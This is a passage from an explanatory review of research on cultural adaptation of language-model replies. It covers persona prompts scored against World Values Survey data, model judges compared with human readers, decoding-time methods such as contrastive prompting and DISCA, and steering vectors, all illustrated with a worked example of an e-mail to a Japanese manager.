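Newer models still respond to cultural prompts, but the size of the effect depends on how the prompt mentions the country. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt, including direct instructions and mock interviews. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of mentioning a country on 101 WVS questions, covering 13 countries and seven languages. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the distance between a model's answers and those of the country's respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt mentioned no country, the distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in 2026, and the other two models are older.

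| Model | "I am from X" | "Answer as if you are from X" | "How do you think someone from X would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three prompts worked about equally well. Even GPT-5.4's best result removed only about a fifth of the distance. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the models gave single answers, which can't fully match a population whose members disagree. Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the prediction questions, mostly because it refused, so its score is less comparable.

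The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States. All four models improved most clearly on religion. They did much worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and failed to capture the high trust that Chinese respondents report. Models seem to reproduce the broad contrasts between countries better than the details.

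Models' answers may also be out of date. Daryani and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times since about 1999. The models generally placed countries near their most recent survey positions, but lagged by several years. They also reproduced only part of the change over time, showed change in countries where there had been little, and missed most reversals in a trend. A model whose answers are close to the latest survey may therefore still fail to reflect later changes in attitudes.

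### Disagreement within a country

Survey distance usually compares averages, which can hide disagreement. If half of a country's people answer 2 on a ten-point scale and the other half answer 8 (again, invented numbers), a model that always answers 5 has a distance of zero, although nobody gave that answer. Comparing a model with the most common answer can also hide disagreement. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who found that much of the apparent match between models and populations comes from models giving the majority answer.

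Detailed personas don't always solve this. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that persona prompts work better when people largely agree than when their opinions diverge. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) notes that simulated groups can become caricatures, with stereotypical traits instead of realistic variation.

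Abels and colleagues address the problem in two steps, first building personas from real people's values instead of their age or nationality. For example, they take individual Ghanaians' answers to the questions behind the cultural map, turn them into short descriptions, and have the model answer other WVS questions as each of these people. For most combinations of model and country, averaging the personas' answers gave more accurate national results than naming the country did, with the largest gains for underrepresented countries such as Ghana. But the simulated people still disagreed with each other much less than real people do.

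The second step therefore spreads out the answers without changing their average. If the model gives option k a probability p(k), and r(k) is the option's value on the scale, the adjusted probability is

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) · exp(β · r(k)).

A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution. This alone would pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose β to restore the original average. They estimate T from other questions with known human answers. The adjusted distributions came much closer to the real ones, including on questions not used to estimate T. But both steps require survey data from the target population, so the method is far harder to use than naming a country in the prompt. It improves predictions about populations, not about individual readers.

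### From survey answers to ordinary replies

A large drop in survey distance is good evidence that a model has information about a country's values that it does not use by default. The words "born in Jordan" contain no facts about Jordanian attitudes, so GPT-4o must have supplied them. But it may have learned them partly from publications about the surveys. Abels and colleagues caution that models may recall the values on the cultural map more easily than less documented aspects of culture.

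It is less clear whether a model uses this information when it writes. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that survey answers predict a model's behaviour in everyday use, and they did not test longer texts. Of these prompts, "I am from X" is the closest to ordinary conversation, and it produced the smallest gains for all four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested. A larger gain is also not necessarily better, since a Jordanian who asks for advice about a divorce may not want the average Jordanian's opinion of divorce.

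A good match on some values may not extend to others, let alone to manners. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on one or two of Hofstede's dimensions and compared these groups with those based on all six. The agreement was close to chance, both for the human data and for the models' answers. The ten map questions cover topics such as God and abortion, but none covers manners, for example how to turn down an invitation.

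A model whose survey answers differ greatly from a country's may still write replies that suit readers there. For example, it could misjudge how much Japanese people trust their institutions and still write a graceful refusal of a manager's dinner invitation. Someone therefore has to read the messages to find out whether a cultural prompt improves them.

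## Prompting tested on written replies

Tenzer and colleagues did have people read the messages. Their five e-mails from American subordinates to supervisors were the work-event refusal mentioned earlier, a request for a deadline extension, an objection to a timeline, an apology for wrong data and a thank-you note. GPT-4.5 translated each into Japanese under each of three prompts.

The first prompt was only a request for a translation. The second included the role of a translator who knows Japanese business etiquette, the context that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and an instruction to use a polite tone. The third added a paragraph of norms, such as using the supervisor's family name and job title, opening with a set phrase, signing with a full name, avoiding direct refusals and apologising more often.

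A native speaker labelled features of the language in all 15 translations. Fifty other native speakers, recruited online, then rated every translation on seven-point scales for how appropriate it was and how willing they would be to go along with it.

| | English originals | Translate only | Name the audience | State the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Family names | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
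| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intensifiers, mostly of thanks or apology in the Japanese | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecating phrases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Appropriateness (1–7) | | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply (1–7) | | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

(The first names in the last column come from signatures with full names.)

The prompts changed the wording a lot but the ratings only a little. Stating the norms raised appropriateness by 0.31 points over a plain translation, just over a third of a standard deviation. About two thirds of that gain came with the second prompt, and the further gain from the third was not statistically significant. For willingness to comply, only the difference between the first and third prompts was statistically significant. Readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate, and since nobody rated e-mails by Japanese employees, it is unclear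 how much room for improvement was left.

Tenzer and colleagues conclude that one line about the reader's culture is enough to improve replies noticeably. But their second prompt contained more than that line, including a request for politeness, so the experiment doesn't show what the line would achieve alone.

The readers never saw the English originals, so they could not tell whether a translation had changed the meaning. In the request for an extension, the American writer explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation from the third prompt adds "my failure to check properly". This may be good manners in Japanese, but it also makes the writer take some of the blame.

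### The message to the manager

Suppose the manager in the running example is Kenji Tanaka, a department head, and the employee wants the refusal in Japanese. Based on the pattern in the e-mails, a plain translation would probably begin with "Kenji-san", a prompt that names the audience would give "Tanaka-san", and one that states the norms would give "Tanaka-buchō", which uses his job title.

The reply would probably still include the basketball tickets with all three prompts. The translations kept the reasons in the originals, and the list of norms covers neither year-end parties nor the tendency of Japanese excuses to be vague. The employee would have to add that the dinner is the department's *bōnenkai* and that the reason should stay general.

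It would also be wise to ask the model to make any refusal clear, because the third prompt tells it to avoid direct refusals. Readers in the study judged whether an e-mail was appropriate but weren't asked what they thought it meant. The instruction to avoid direct refusals had little effect, however, as the translations were about equally direct under all three prompts.

Less of this applies if the message is in English. "Dear Tanaka-san" still works, but Japanese honorific verb forms have no English equivalent.

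### Inferring a background and acting on it

A user may not think to describe the reader, and the model then has to rely on clues. Miao and colleagues tested this with a dataset called CAPRI, in the experiment described earlier where models recognised a user's country but often chose the wrong units. CAPRI contains 4,992 conversations about 172 pictures and covers ten countries. The researchers wrote scripts with two gaps and filled the gaps with details from each country. In one script, a customer asks about a thermometer and gives a name and a phone number, such as Antoine and 06 12 34 56 78 for France.

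Of these conversations, 3,672 concern temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, for which each country has a standard unit. People who had lived in the relevant country chose the right unit 91% of the time. Without any clues, the models were right about 30–60% of the time, because they could guess a common unit. With clues, they improved only slowly, even though they could usually name the country by then.

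The models failed despite a prompt to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. A general request for cultural sensitivity is therefore not enough, even when the model can identify the culture. Adding "I am from France" to the conversation narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama.

Asking for the steps in sequence worked better. Letting the models reason before answering helped, but less than also telling them to work out the user's background first. Miao and colleagues searched the written reasoning for explicit links between background and unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". When told to work out the background first, the largest Gemma 4 model made such links in 93% of cases, but two smaller ones did so in only 37% and 3%. The search missed links that the models left implicit, so these figures are probably too low.

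The employee could use this method by asking the model to list the reader's position, the occasion and the relevant conventions before it writes, but CAPRI doesn't show whether this helps with open-ended writing.

CAPRI also shows that a model can react to a cultural clue without adapting to the culture. Miao and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ten clocks and asked whether it was morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night. People in different countries divide the day differently. But the first clue changed one of the model's answers from "evening" to "night" in nine of the ten countries, so it had much the same effect whichever country it indicated.

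### Fit against quality

Adapting a text can also damage it. Singh and colleagues measured this in 1,110 dialogues from *Friends*. Three annotators from India marked 3,192 items that might be foreign to an Indian audience or unsuitable for it, such as Thanksgiving and sexual jokes. The prompt asked for an Indian version in English that kept the characters' names and the original intent, and included two worked examples. A model judge, a language model that scores replies in place of human readers, then rated each new dialogue from 1 to 5.

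| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked items changed | 45% | 83% | 80% |
| Localisation | 3.53 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Naturalness | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Content preservation | 4.56 | 4.03 | 4.27 |
| Stereotyping (lower is better) | 1.18 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

Llama 2 adapted the dialogues least and did best on everything else. This is partly automatic, because a model that changed nothing would preserve the content perfectly. But within Llama 2's own output, the more localised dialogues also tended to be less natural and more stereotyped.

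The size of the trade-off depends on the model. The two Llama 3 models changed about the same share of the marked items, but the larger one scored better on all four ratings, and its more localised dialogues were no less natural than the others. Good substitutions require knowing how things are used as well as where they come from. Replacing the burger chain Wendy's with Haldiram's, an Indian chain, works well, but replacing "jimmies" (ice cream sprinkles) with tamarind chutney gives an Indian food that is an odd topping for ice cream. All three models are now old, so the scores are a better guide to the kind of trade-off to expect than to its present size.

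### Does naming a country produce stereotypes?

A model that is told to write for a country may simply add stock details. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to identify the intended nationality, then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality until the classifier did no better than chance. This took between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model, and 11% for GPT-4o mini. Removing random words had a weaker effect.

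What remained was more similar across nationalities than the original stories had been. A child loved to play baseball, cricket or hockey, depending on the country, and went to a school with a local-sounding name. In some South Korean stories, the school was named after the *hanbok*, a traditional dress.

The study is good evidence of shallow adaptation, but weaker evidence of offensive stereotypes. Bhatt and colleagues compared the distinctive words with a list of stereotypes that residents of each country had confirmed. Only 61 countries had any matches. On average, the matching words were offensive for 19 of these countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, and neutral or inoffensive for the other 42. In GPT-4o mini's stories, Australia had the highest share of distinctive words on the list, at under 2%, so some countries' averages may depend on very few words. Every prompt also named a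 nationality, so the study can't show whether naming one made the stories worse.

Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and measured how similar the stories were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The sentence raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, which is within the margin of error. Some increase is expected if all the stories now take place in Turkey. A language model acting as judge also rated the stories with the sentence as more stereotyped, and those from a steered model as less so.

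Models can still stereotype when the prompt leaves out the country's name. When *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced nationalities with typical names in a test of social bias, models made fewer stereotyped errors but still made some. So the name "Kenji" alone could prompt a stereotype. If the prompt states cultural norms, the person who writes it may supply the stereotype. Tenzer and colleagues' third prompt describes Japan as "high-context, high power-distance, and collectivist", which may not fit a particular manager.

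Naming a country in the prompt thus seems to make replies somewhat more uniform and to encourage stock details, at least in stories by older models. It is unclear whether it does the same to a short e-mail, such as an apology, which has less room for local detail.

### A profile that changes during the conversation

One possible remedy is to avoid settling on a single country. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, built a system that revises its picture of the user after every message, without any training. It starts from a list of countries and their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, and a language model picks the few that best match how the user writes. After each message, the model estimates how likely it is that the user comes from each country, given the conversation so far (the prior), and how well the new message fits that country (the fit). The system combines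 the two into a weight:

weight(i) = prior(i) · fit(i) / Σ prior(j) · fit(j), with the sum running over the countries under consideration.

It drops countries with low weights, suggests new ones and averages the scores of those that remain. The model also scores the user's style directly, and the system blends the two results:

profile = (1 − λ) · (weighted average of the countries) + λ · (observed style).

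Suppose two countries remain, with individualism scores of 90 and 40 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Their weighted average is 50. If the user's own style scores 80 and λ is 0.5, the profile's individualism score is 65. The system uses this profile, along with notes on the user's beliefs and aims, to plan and write its reply.

Dai and colleagues tested the system on CEDAR, which measures how well models recognise culture-specific emotions in seven languages. The table shows average scores on CEDAR's text questions.

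| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4 | 37.1 |
| Role-play in the first person | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Role-play in the third person | 34.8 | 39.5 |
| Profile of the best-matching country only | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| Changing mixture of countries | 41.9 | 41.8 |

The mixture clearly beat role-play, but using only the best-matching country did almost as well. On questions with pictures, the mixture beat a single country by 2.6 points for Gemma and 0.5 for Qwen. In SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations, the system raised the overall score of Qwen2.5 7B from 3.56 to 3.80. Removing the cultural profile lowered the score to 3.61, and removing the memory of earlier messages lowered it to 3.65, so the gain did not come from the cultural profile alone.

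Neither benchmark measures stereotyping, so these results don't settle that criticism. The system also still relies on national averages. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who stresses personal autonomy, which shifts the profile towards countries such as the United States. That shift relies on a generalisation about Americans, and the user might stress autonomy just because they are in a hurry. A mixture can at least represent someone who fits no single country, but it describes the person in the conversation. In the running example, that person is the American employee, not the Japanese manager who will read the message.

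### Human readers and model judges

Many of these scores come from model judges, which are far cheaper than human readers. Singh and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings of 100 dialogues. The rank correlations were 0.60 for localisation, 0.47 for stereotyping and 0.39 for content preservation, which they took as support for using the judge. *DIWALI* (2025), which also concerns texts adapted for India, warns against model judges because they scored cultural relevance higher than five human raters did. Both findings can be true, since a judge may put texts in roughly the right order and still rate all of them too highly.

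*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares the scores that Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator gave to 1,238 answers about the Igbo, a people of Nigeria. On one of the four criteria, the two ranked the answers very similarly (a correlation of 0.88), but the model's average score was twice the human's. On two other criteria they hardly agreed, and the model's average was about ten times the human's. With only one annotator, some of the disagreement could be due to that person's own standards.

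How well a model judges also depends on the culture. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 members of five African communities to rate illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes from 0 to 100, and gave five models, including GPT-5.5, the same task. The models' scores correlated strongly with those of Luo readers in Kenya (0.82–0.89) and Hausa readers in Nigeria (0.67–0.80). For Xhosa readers in South Africa, no model's correlation was statistically significant. For Xichangana readers in Mozambique, the models' scores were 35–45 points too high. The readers objected to stereotypes and to faults that outsiders would find harder to spot, such as local details forced in where they didn't belong and the wrong form of address.

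Model judges are more reliable when they have a clear standard. *The Culture Within* (2026) asked two model judges whether replies followed a documented norm, and they agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time. In *CURE* (2025), a judge's scores for 400 replies correlated at 0.72–0.81 with those of trained annotators who used the same scoring guide. When the judge and annotators disagreed strongly, the most common reason was a distinction between subgroups within a culture. But applying a written standard is different from reacting as a reader, because a message can follow every documented norm and still sound odd.

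Researchers also cannot correct the judges' scores by simply lowering them. The judges in *The Culture Within* were usually stricter than the annotators, and in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. Researchers therefore need some human ratings from each community before they can interpret a judge's scores.

Tenzer and colleagues selected their raters by native language, without requiring management experience, and asked them to judge the e-mails as a supervisor would. Actual department heads might be harder to please, or might care less about titles than the etiquette guides suggest.

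## Guiding generation through the scores of possible outputs

A prompt can change a model's logits without changing its reply. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) told Llama 2 7B that the official language of France is English, instructed it to rely on the information provided, and asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country. This raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. "French" still had the higher logit, so the model answered "French".

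The same could happen in the message to the Japanese manager. Suppose a cultural prompt lowers the logit of "Kenji" from 3 to 2.8 and raises that of "Mr" from 2 to 2.6. If no other token is likely, "Kenji" still has a probability of 55%. A developer who can act on the scores can amplify the prompt's effect, add a score for cultural fit to each token, or have the model write several replies and keep the best. Researchers have tested the third method for adapting replies to a culture, but the main studies of the first two had other aims.

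### Amplifying a cultural prompt

To amplify a prompt, the program runs the model twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the logits:

z(i) = z_with(i) + α · (z_with(i) − z_without(i))

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary prompting, and setting it to 1 doubles the prompt's effect. In the example, α = 1 lowers the score of "Kenji" to 2.6 and raises that of "Mr" to 3.2, which gives "Mr" a probability of 65%. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the prompt, which might help if a model goes too far when told to answer as a Japanese person.

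The formula can also promote absurd tokens. If the prompt raises the logit of "Honourable" from −6 to −1, the word remains very unlikely, but with α = 1 its logit becomes 4 and it beats "Mr". Contrastive decoding, the original version of this technique, contrasts a strong model with a weak one. As *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) explains, it first discards every token whose probability under the strong model is below a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 10%, the cutoff is 2.3 below the highest logit. Here that is 0.5, so "Honourable", at −1, is discarded. The two studies below do not include this safeguard in their formulas.

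He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, amplified the influence of facts about the user. Fifteen people rated film descriptions that Llama 2 7B wrote for fans of a particular genre, and found them more personalised at higher strengths (rank correlation 0.67). Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6%. But more personalisation is not always better. At the highest strength, when a comedy fan asked about *Blade Runner 2049*, a bleak science fiction film, the model described its humorous exchanges. Amplifying a user's culture might similarly add stereotypes where they don't belong, such as cherry blossom in a refusal.

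*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a specific prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and amplifies the difference by a factor α. The paper's closest test to a cultural persona measures how far a persona's statements shift a model's stance on 32 matters of personality, politics, ethics and risk. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.71 with α = 1 and to 0.73 with α = 2. However, when told to answer as a good student, Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.5% of school mathematics problems with α = 0 but only 65.5% with α = 2. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with α between 0.5 and 1.

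The choice of prompt to subtract also matters. Dong and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to act as a specialist and refuse questions outside its field. When they subtracted the default prompt with α = 1, the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 73%. When they instead subtracted a prompt for an assistant that answers everything, it still accepted 98%, though it also refused fewer of the irrelevant questions. By analogy, a developer might contrast "The reader is a Japanese manager" with "The reader is an American manager", so that the difference reflects the reader's country and not their job.

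He et al. mention cultural information as a possible use of their method, but neither study tested national culture. Both methods roughly double the computation.

### Adding a reward for cultural fit

A reward model is a model trained to give a text a single score, usually from people's choices between pairs of replies. *ARGS* (2024) adds this score to the logit of each candidate token:

score(i) = z(i) + w · r(text so far, followed by token i)

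Here *r* is the reward and *w* its weight. *ARGS* aims at general human preferences, but in principle a developer could use a reward model trained on Japanese readers' judgements instead.

One drawback is the amount of computation required. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that use rewards, points out that the program has to query the reward model for every candidate token at every step. Another drawback is that the reward model has to judge unfinished text. *TreeBoN* (2024) found that a reward model's score for the first third of a reply had little correlation with its score for the whole. For example, a reply that begins by politely thanking the manager for the invitation could go on to accept, refuse gracefully or refuse bluntly.

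*On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (2025) computes a reward *r* from the model's own probabilities when the prompt states a principle, so it needs no separate reward model. It then multiplies each token's probability by exp(*r*/β), which is equivalent to adding *r*/β to the token's logit. If *r* is the difference between a token's log probabilities with and without the principle, this is the same as amplifying the prompt with α = 1/β, so the two techniques overlap. The principle could be a cultural norm.

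### Choosing among complete replies

Choosing among N complete replies is the simplest technique, and the scorer sees finished text.

*CRISP* (2026) trained reward models on pairs of replies to judge whether behaviour suits a cultural situation, then used them to choose among a model's answers to questions about such situations. On two benchmarks, the chosen answers were better than random picks and those chosen by general reward models. Choosing from 16 answers instead of 8 improved the results further. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used the same selection method to rank reward models on multilingual cultural tasks.

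Choosing among drafts helps only if the model sometimes writes a suitable reply. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of addressing the manager correctly, the chance that at least one does is 57% with 8 drafts and 81% with 16. If the model never uses the right form of address, extra drafts won't help, so it makes sense to combine this technique with a good prompt.

The scorer also has to rank the drafts correctly. It can rate them all too highly, as the model judges did with stories for Xichangana readers in Mozambique, as long as the best draft still comes first. The judges whose scores had no clear relation to Xhosa readers' scores would be a bigger problem, because their choices might be little better than random.

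### DISCA: a panel of survey personas

Training a reward model for every country would require data that many countries lack. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead use survey data in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Their method, DISCA, adjusts a model's scores for a fixed set of answers.

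They tested it mainly on MultiTP, a multilingual version of the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. Each dilemma is written in the country's own language and contrasts two groups that differ in species, gender, age, fitness, social status or number. The model answers A or B.

DISCA begins with four persona prompts per country, which represent a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and the population as a whole. Each describes ten values, such as religiosity and trust in strangers, using averages from the WVS. The personas can be very similar. For example, the four American ones differ only in age, national pride and views on contested moral issues.

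For each persona, DISCA calculates the gap between the two answers as the logit of B minus the logit of A. It presents every dilemma with the options in both orders so that a preference for a letter cancels out. It then averages the four gaps, partly because a single persona tends to overshoot.

The average is less reliable when the personas disagree. Dao-Sy and colleagues derive how much less from a simple model in which each persona's gap is the population's true gap plus random error with variance τ². If Δ is the true shift, from the model's unadapted gap to the population's gap, then the best fraction of the personas' average shift to apply is

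γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N)

where N is the number of personas and "best" means the smallest expected squared error. Suppose the unadapted gap is −0.4, so the model leans towards A, the personas average 0.5, and the true shift is 0.9. The table compares two panels with this average.

| Gaps of the four personas | Estimated τ² | Fraction γ | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
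| −1.5, −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3.33 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

When the personas roughly agree, the model should make almost the whole shift and favour B. When they disagree strongly, it should make only half the shift, which leaves it with almost no preference. The formula assumes that the personas' errors are independent and average to zero. If all four are wrong in the same direction, they will still agree, so γ will be close to 1 when it should be lower.

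DISCA can't use this formula directly because nobody knows the true shift. Instead, it searches near the personas' average for a small refinement that no persona strongly opposes, counting a persona's loss more than twice as heavily as a gain. It runs this search twice with different random samples and shrinks the refinement if the results differ, which happens more often when the personas disagree. The shrinking affects only the refinement. The rest of the score mixes the personas' average with the unadapted gap, typically about two thirds to one third in the two models that Dao-Sy and colleagues examined most closely.

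Finally, DISCA keeps a running estimate *d* for the country, which is a moving average of its scores for earlier dilemmas, and combines it with the score for the current one:

final gap = a · d + (1 − a) · current score

The weight *a* is zero for the first 50 dilemmas, then rises to 0.93 by the last of the 310.

### Results on moral dilemmas

For each of the six attributes, Dao-Sy and colleagues calculated how often a model saves one side rather than the other, such as the young rather than the old. They then measured the straight-line distance between these six rates and those of people in the country. The table shows the average distances over 20 countries for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters.

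| Method | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.454 |
| A paragraph on the country's values | 0.452 |
| A fixed change to the logits for each country | 0.439 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Dropout | 0.403 |
| Persona-ensemble prompt | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

DISCA reduced the distance for all seven models tested, by 10–24% for six and by 3% for the smallest. It took about 3.6 times as long as ordinary generation.

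The persona-ensemble prompt, which averages a model's answers under six demographic personas, came close to DISCA, but only with long descriptions. With one-sentence descriptions, the distance was 0.460, slightly worse than with no adaptation. The activation steering was also fairly basic, with one fixed vector per country at a single layer, and Dao-Sy and colleagues say a more thorough search might improve it.

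Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model and averages the answers over several runs, achieved almost half of DISCA's improvement without using any information about the country. This is probably because dropout makes a model less certain, which moderates its answers. As with Llama 3.1's survey scores, moderate answers are never very far from those of any population.

### What produced the gain

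Dao-Sy and colleagues recorded the scores at every stage, so they could recalculate the results with parts of DISCA switched off. They also divided the unadapted model's gaps by a constant, which lowers its confidence without changing which answer it ranks first. The table shows three of the seven models.

| Version | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.849 | 0.454 | 0.453 |
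| No adaptation, gaps divided by 8 | 0.720 | 0.381 | 0.359 |
| Average of the personas | 0.794 | 0.378 | 0.373 |
| Average of the personas, with country estimate | 0.643 | 0.344 | 0.338 |
| DISCA without country estimate | 0.830 | 0.359 | 0.389 |
| Full DISCA | 0.668 | 0.346 | 0.362 |

Averaging the personas and adding the country estimate did at least as well as full DISCA on six of the seven models. Removing the refinement slightly improved the results on all seven. The rule about disagreement, which gives the method its name, therefore contributed nothing to the average improvement. On the two models with the most detailed records, the refinement was typically 1% or less of the personas' average gap.

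Dividing the gaps by 8 beat full DISCA on four of the seven models. This comparison favours the simpler method, because Dao-Sy and colleagues chose 8 with access to the human answers. But it confirms that part of DISCA's gain comes from making the models less certain, not from knowledge of a culture.

The country estimate helped most models a lot, but it would be hard to use in practice. It depends on the earlier dilemmas and their order, and it pools all six attributes. By the last dilemma, only 7% of the weight is on the one the model is answering, and the rest is on earlier ones. This can improve an average over hundreds of dilemmas, but it is a strange way to decide a particular case. An assistant that receives single questions from many countries would also have no series of earlier dilemmas to use. Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest calculating the estimate in advance from a separate set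 of questions.

They also gave DISCA the wrong country's profile. For Qwen2.5 7B, the distance rose only from 0.356 to 0.357 with a random country and to 0.359 with the most different one. For the 14B version, it rose from 0.395 to 0.412 and 0.416. Even then, the right profile gave the better result in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. A country's adapted answers were also no closer to its own people's preferences than to those of randomly assigned countries. Most of the gain on these two models thus seems to come from making the answers more like those of people in general rather than from adapting them to a particular country.

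### From dilemmas to written passages

DISCA can also choose among complete texts. Dao-Sy and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write five short passages for each prompt, one without a persona and one under each of the four personas. DISCA then picked a passage based on the probability Qwen assigned to each under the different personas. Gemini 3 Flash compared this choice with the passage written without a persona.

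When the prompt didn't name the country, the judge preferred DISCA's passage for cultural fit in 117 of 124 decided pairs. Over 288 prompts, DISCA's passages mentioned 47 things typical of the country, compared with 8 in the passages written without a persona. That baseline is easy to beat, because without a persona the model had no way of knowing the country. Choosing passages by the personas' simple average did just as well, with 49 mentions.

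When the prompt named the country, the judge still preferred DISCA's passage, but in only 88 of 130 decided pairs. The number of typical local references fell from 245 to 189, which could mean less cultural content or fewer stock details, and no human readers compared the passages. So it is unclear how much the personas add once the country is in the prompt.

Other tests also suggest that a good prompt can make the personas unnecessary. On NormAd, a set of questions about whether behaviour is socially acceptable, DISCA raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 55.4% to 57.6% when the prompt gave only the country. When the prompt stated the relevant rule, the unadapted model scored 74.8% and DISCA lowered this to 70.8%. Simply naming the country also worked better than DISCA on two further benchmarks, one about opinions in the Middle East and North Africa and the other about Hofstede's dimensions.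 Dao-Sy and colleagues think the method works best when the target is close to what the WVS measures, which does not include etiquette such as how to decline a dinner invitation.

### Matching a population and serving a reader

A reply can be inappropriate for its reader even when the model matches the population perfectly. Suppose 60% of a country's people would save the younger person in a dilemma and 40% would save the older one. A model that chooses the younger person 60% of the time matches the population exactly, but agrees with a randomly chosen reader only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always chooses the younger person agrees with 60% of readers but matches the population less closely. A model that asks the reader first could do better than either.

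A majority can also hold a view that should not guide the decision. One of the six attributes in MultiTP contrasts high-status people, such as executives, with low-status people, such as the homeless. Where respondents save executives more often, a model has to do the same to score well. Few people would conclude that a hospital's assistant should put executives first, and probably some of the respondents would not either. They were asked about a hypothetical crash rather than how they want a machine to treat them.

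Dao-Sy and colleagues say that a smaller distance means closer agreement with what people reported, and that whether a majority's preference should shape a decision is a separate question. DISCA doesn't reliably protect minorities. In just over half of the dilemmas on two models, its own scoring recorded a loss for at least one of the four personas.

They advise developers to use a person's own stated preferences where possible, never to infer someone's values from their nationality, and to treat strong disagreement among the personas as a reason to hold back or consult a human. For the dinner invitation, the employee should therefore tell the model if the manager signs e-mails as "Ken", since four personas of typical Japanese adults cannot supply that information.

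## Guiding generation through the model's internal activations

A developer can also steer the activations from which the model computes its scores. This requires no reward model or extra drafts.

### How to build a steering vector

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition. The developer runs the model on two sets of texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as requests with and without the sentence "The reader is a Japanese manager", and records the activations *h* at a chosen layer. Subtracting the averages gives the steering vector:

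v = (average of h with the sentence) − (average of h without it)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as being requests for e-mails. During generation, the program replaces *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers are invented.

| Request | With the sentence | Without it | Difference |
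|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a dinner | (2, 5) | (3, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| Ask for an extension | (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Average | (3, 4) | (3.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, 2.5) |

The steering vector is (−0.5, 2.5). Suppose the model is writing a new message without the sentence, and its activations are (3, 2). For simplicity, treat the first number as the logit of "Kenji" and the second as the logit of "Mr", although in a real model more layers would usually follow. Without steering, "Kenji" has a probability of 73%. With α = 0.4, the activations become (2.8, 3.0) and "Mr" has a probability of 55%. With α = 1, they become (2.5, 4.5) and the probability of "Mr" rises to 88%.

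### Replacing the sentence that names a country

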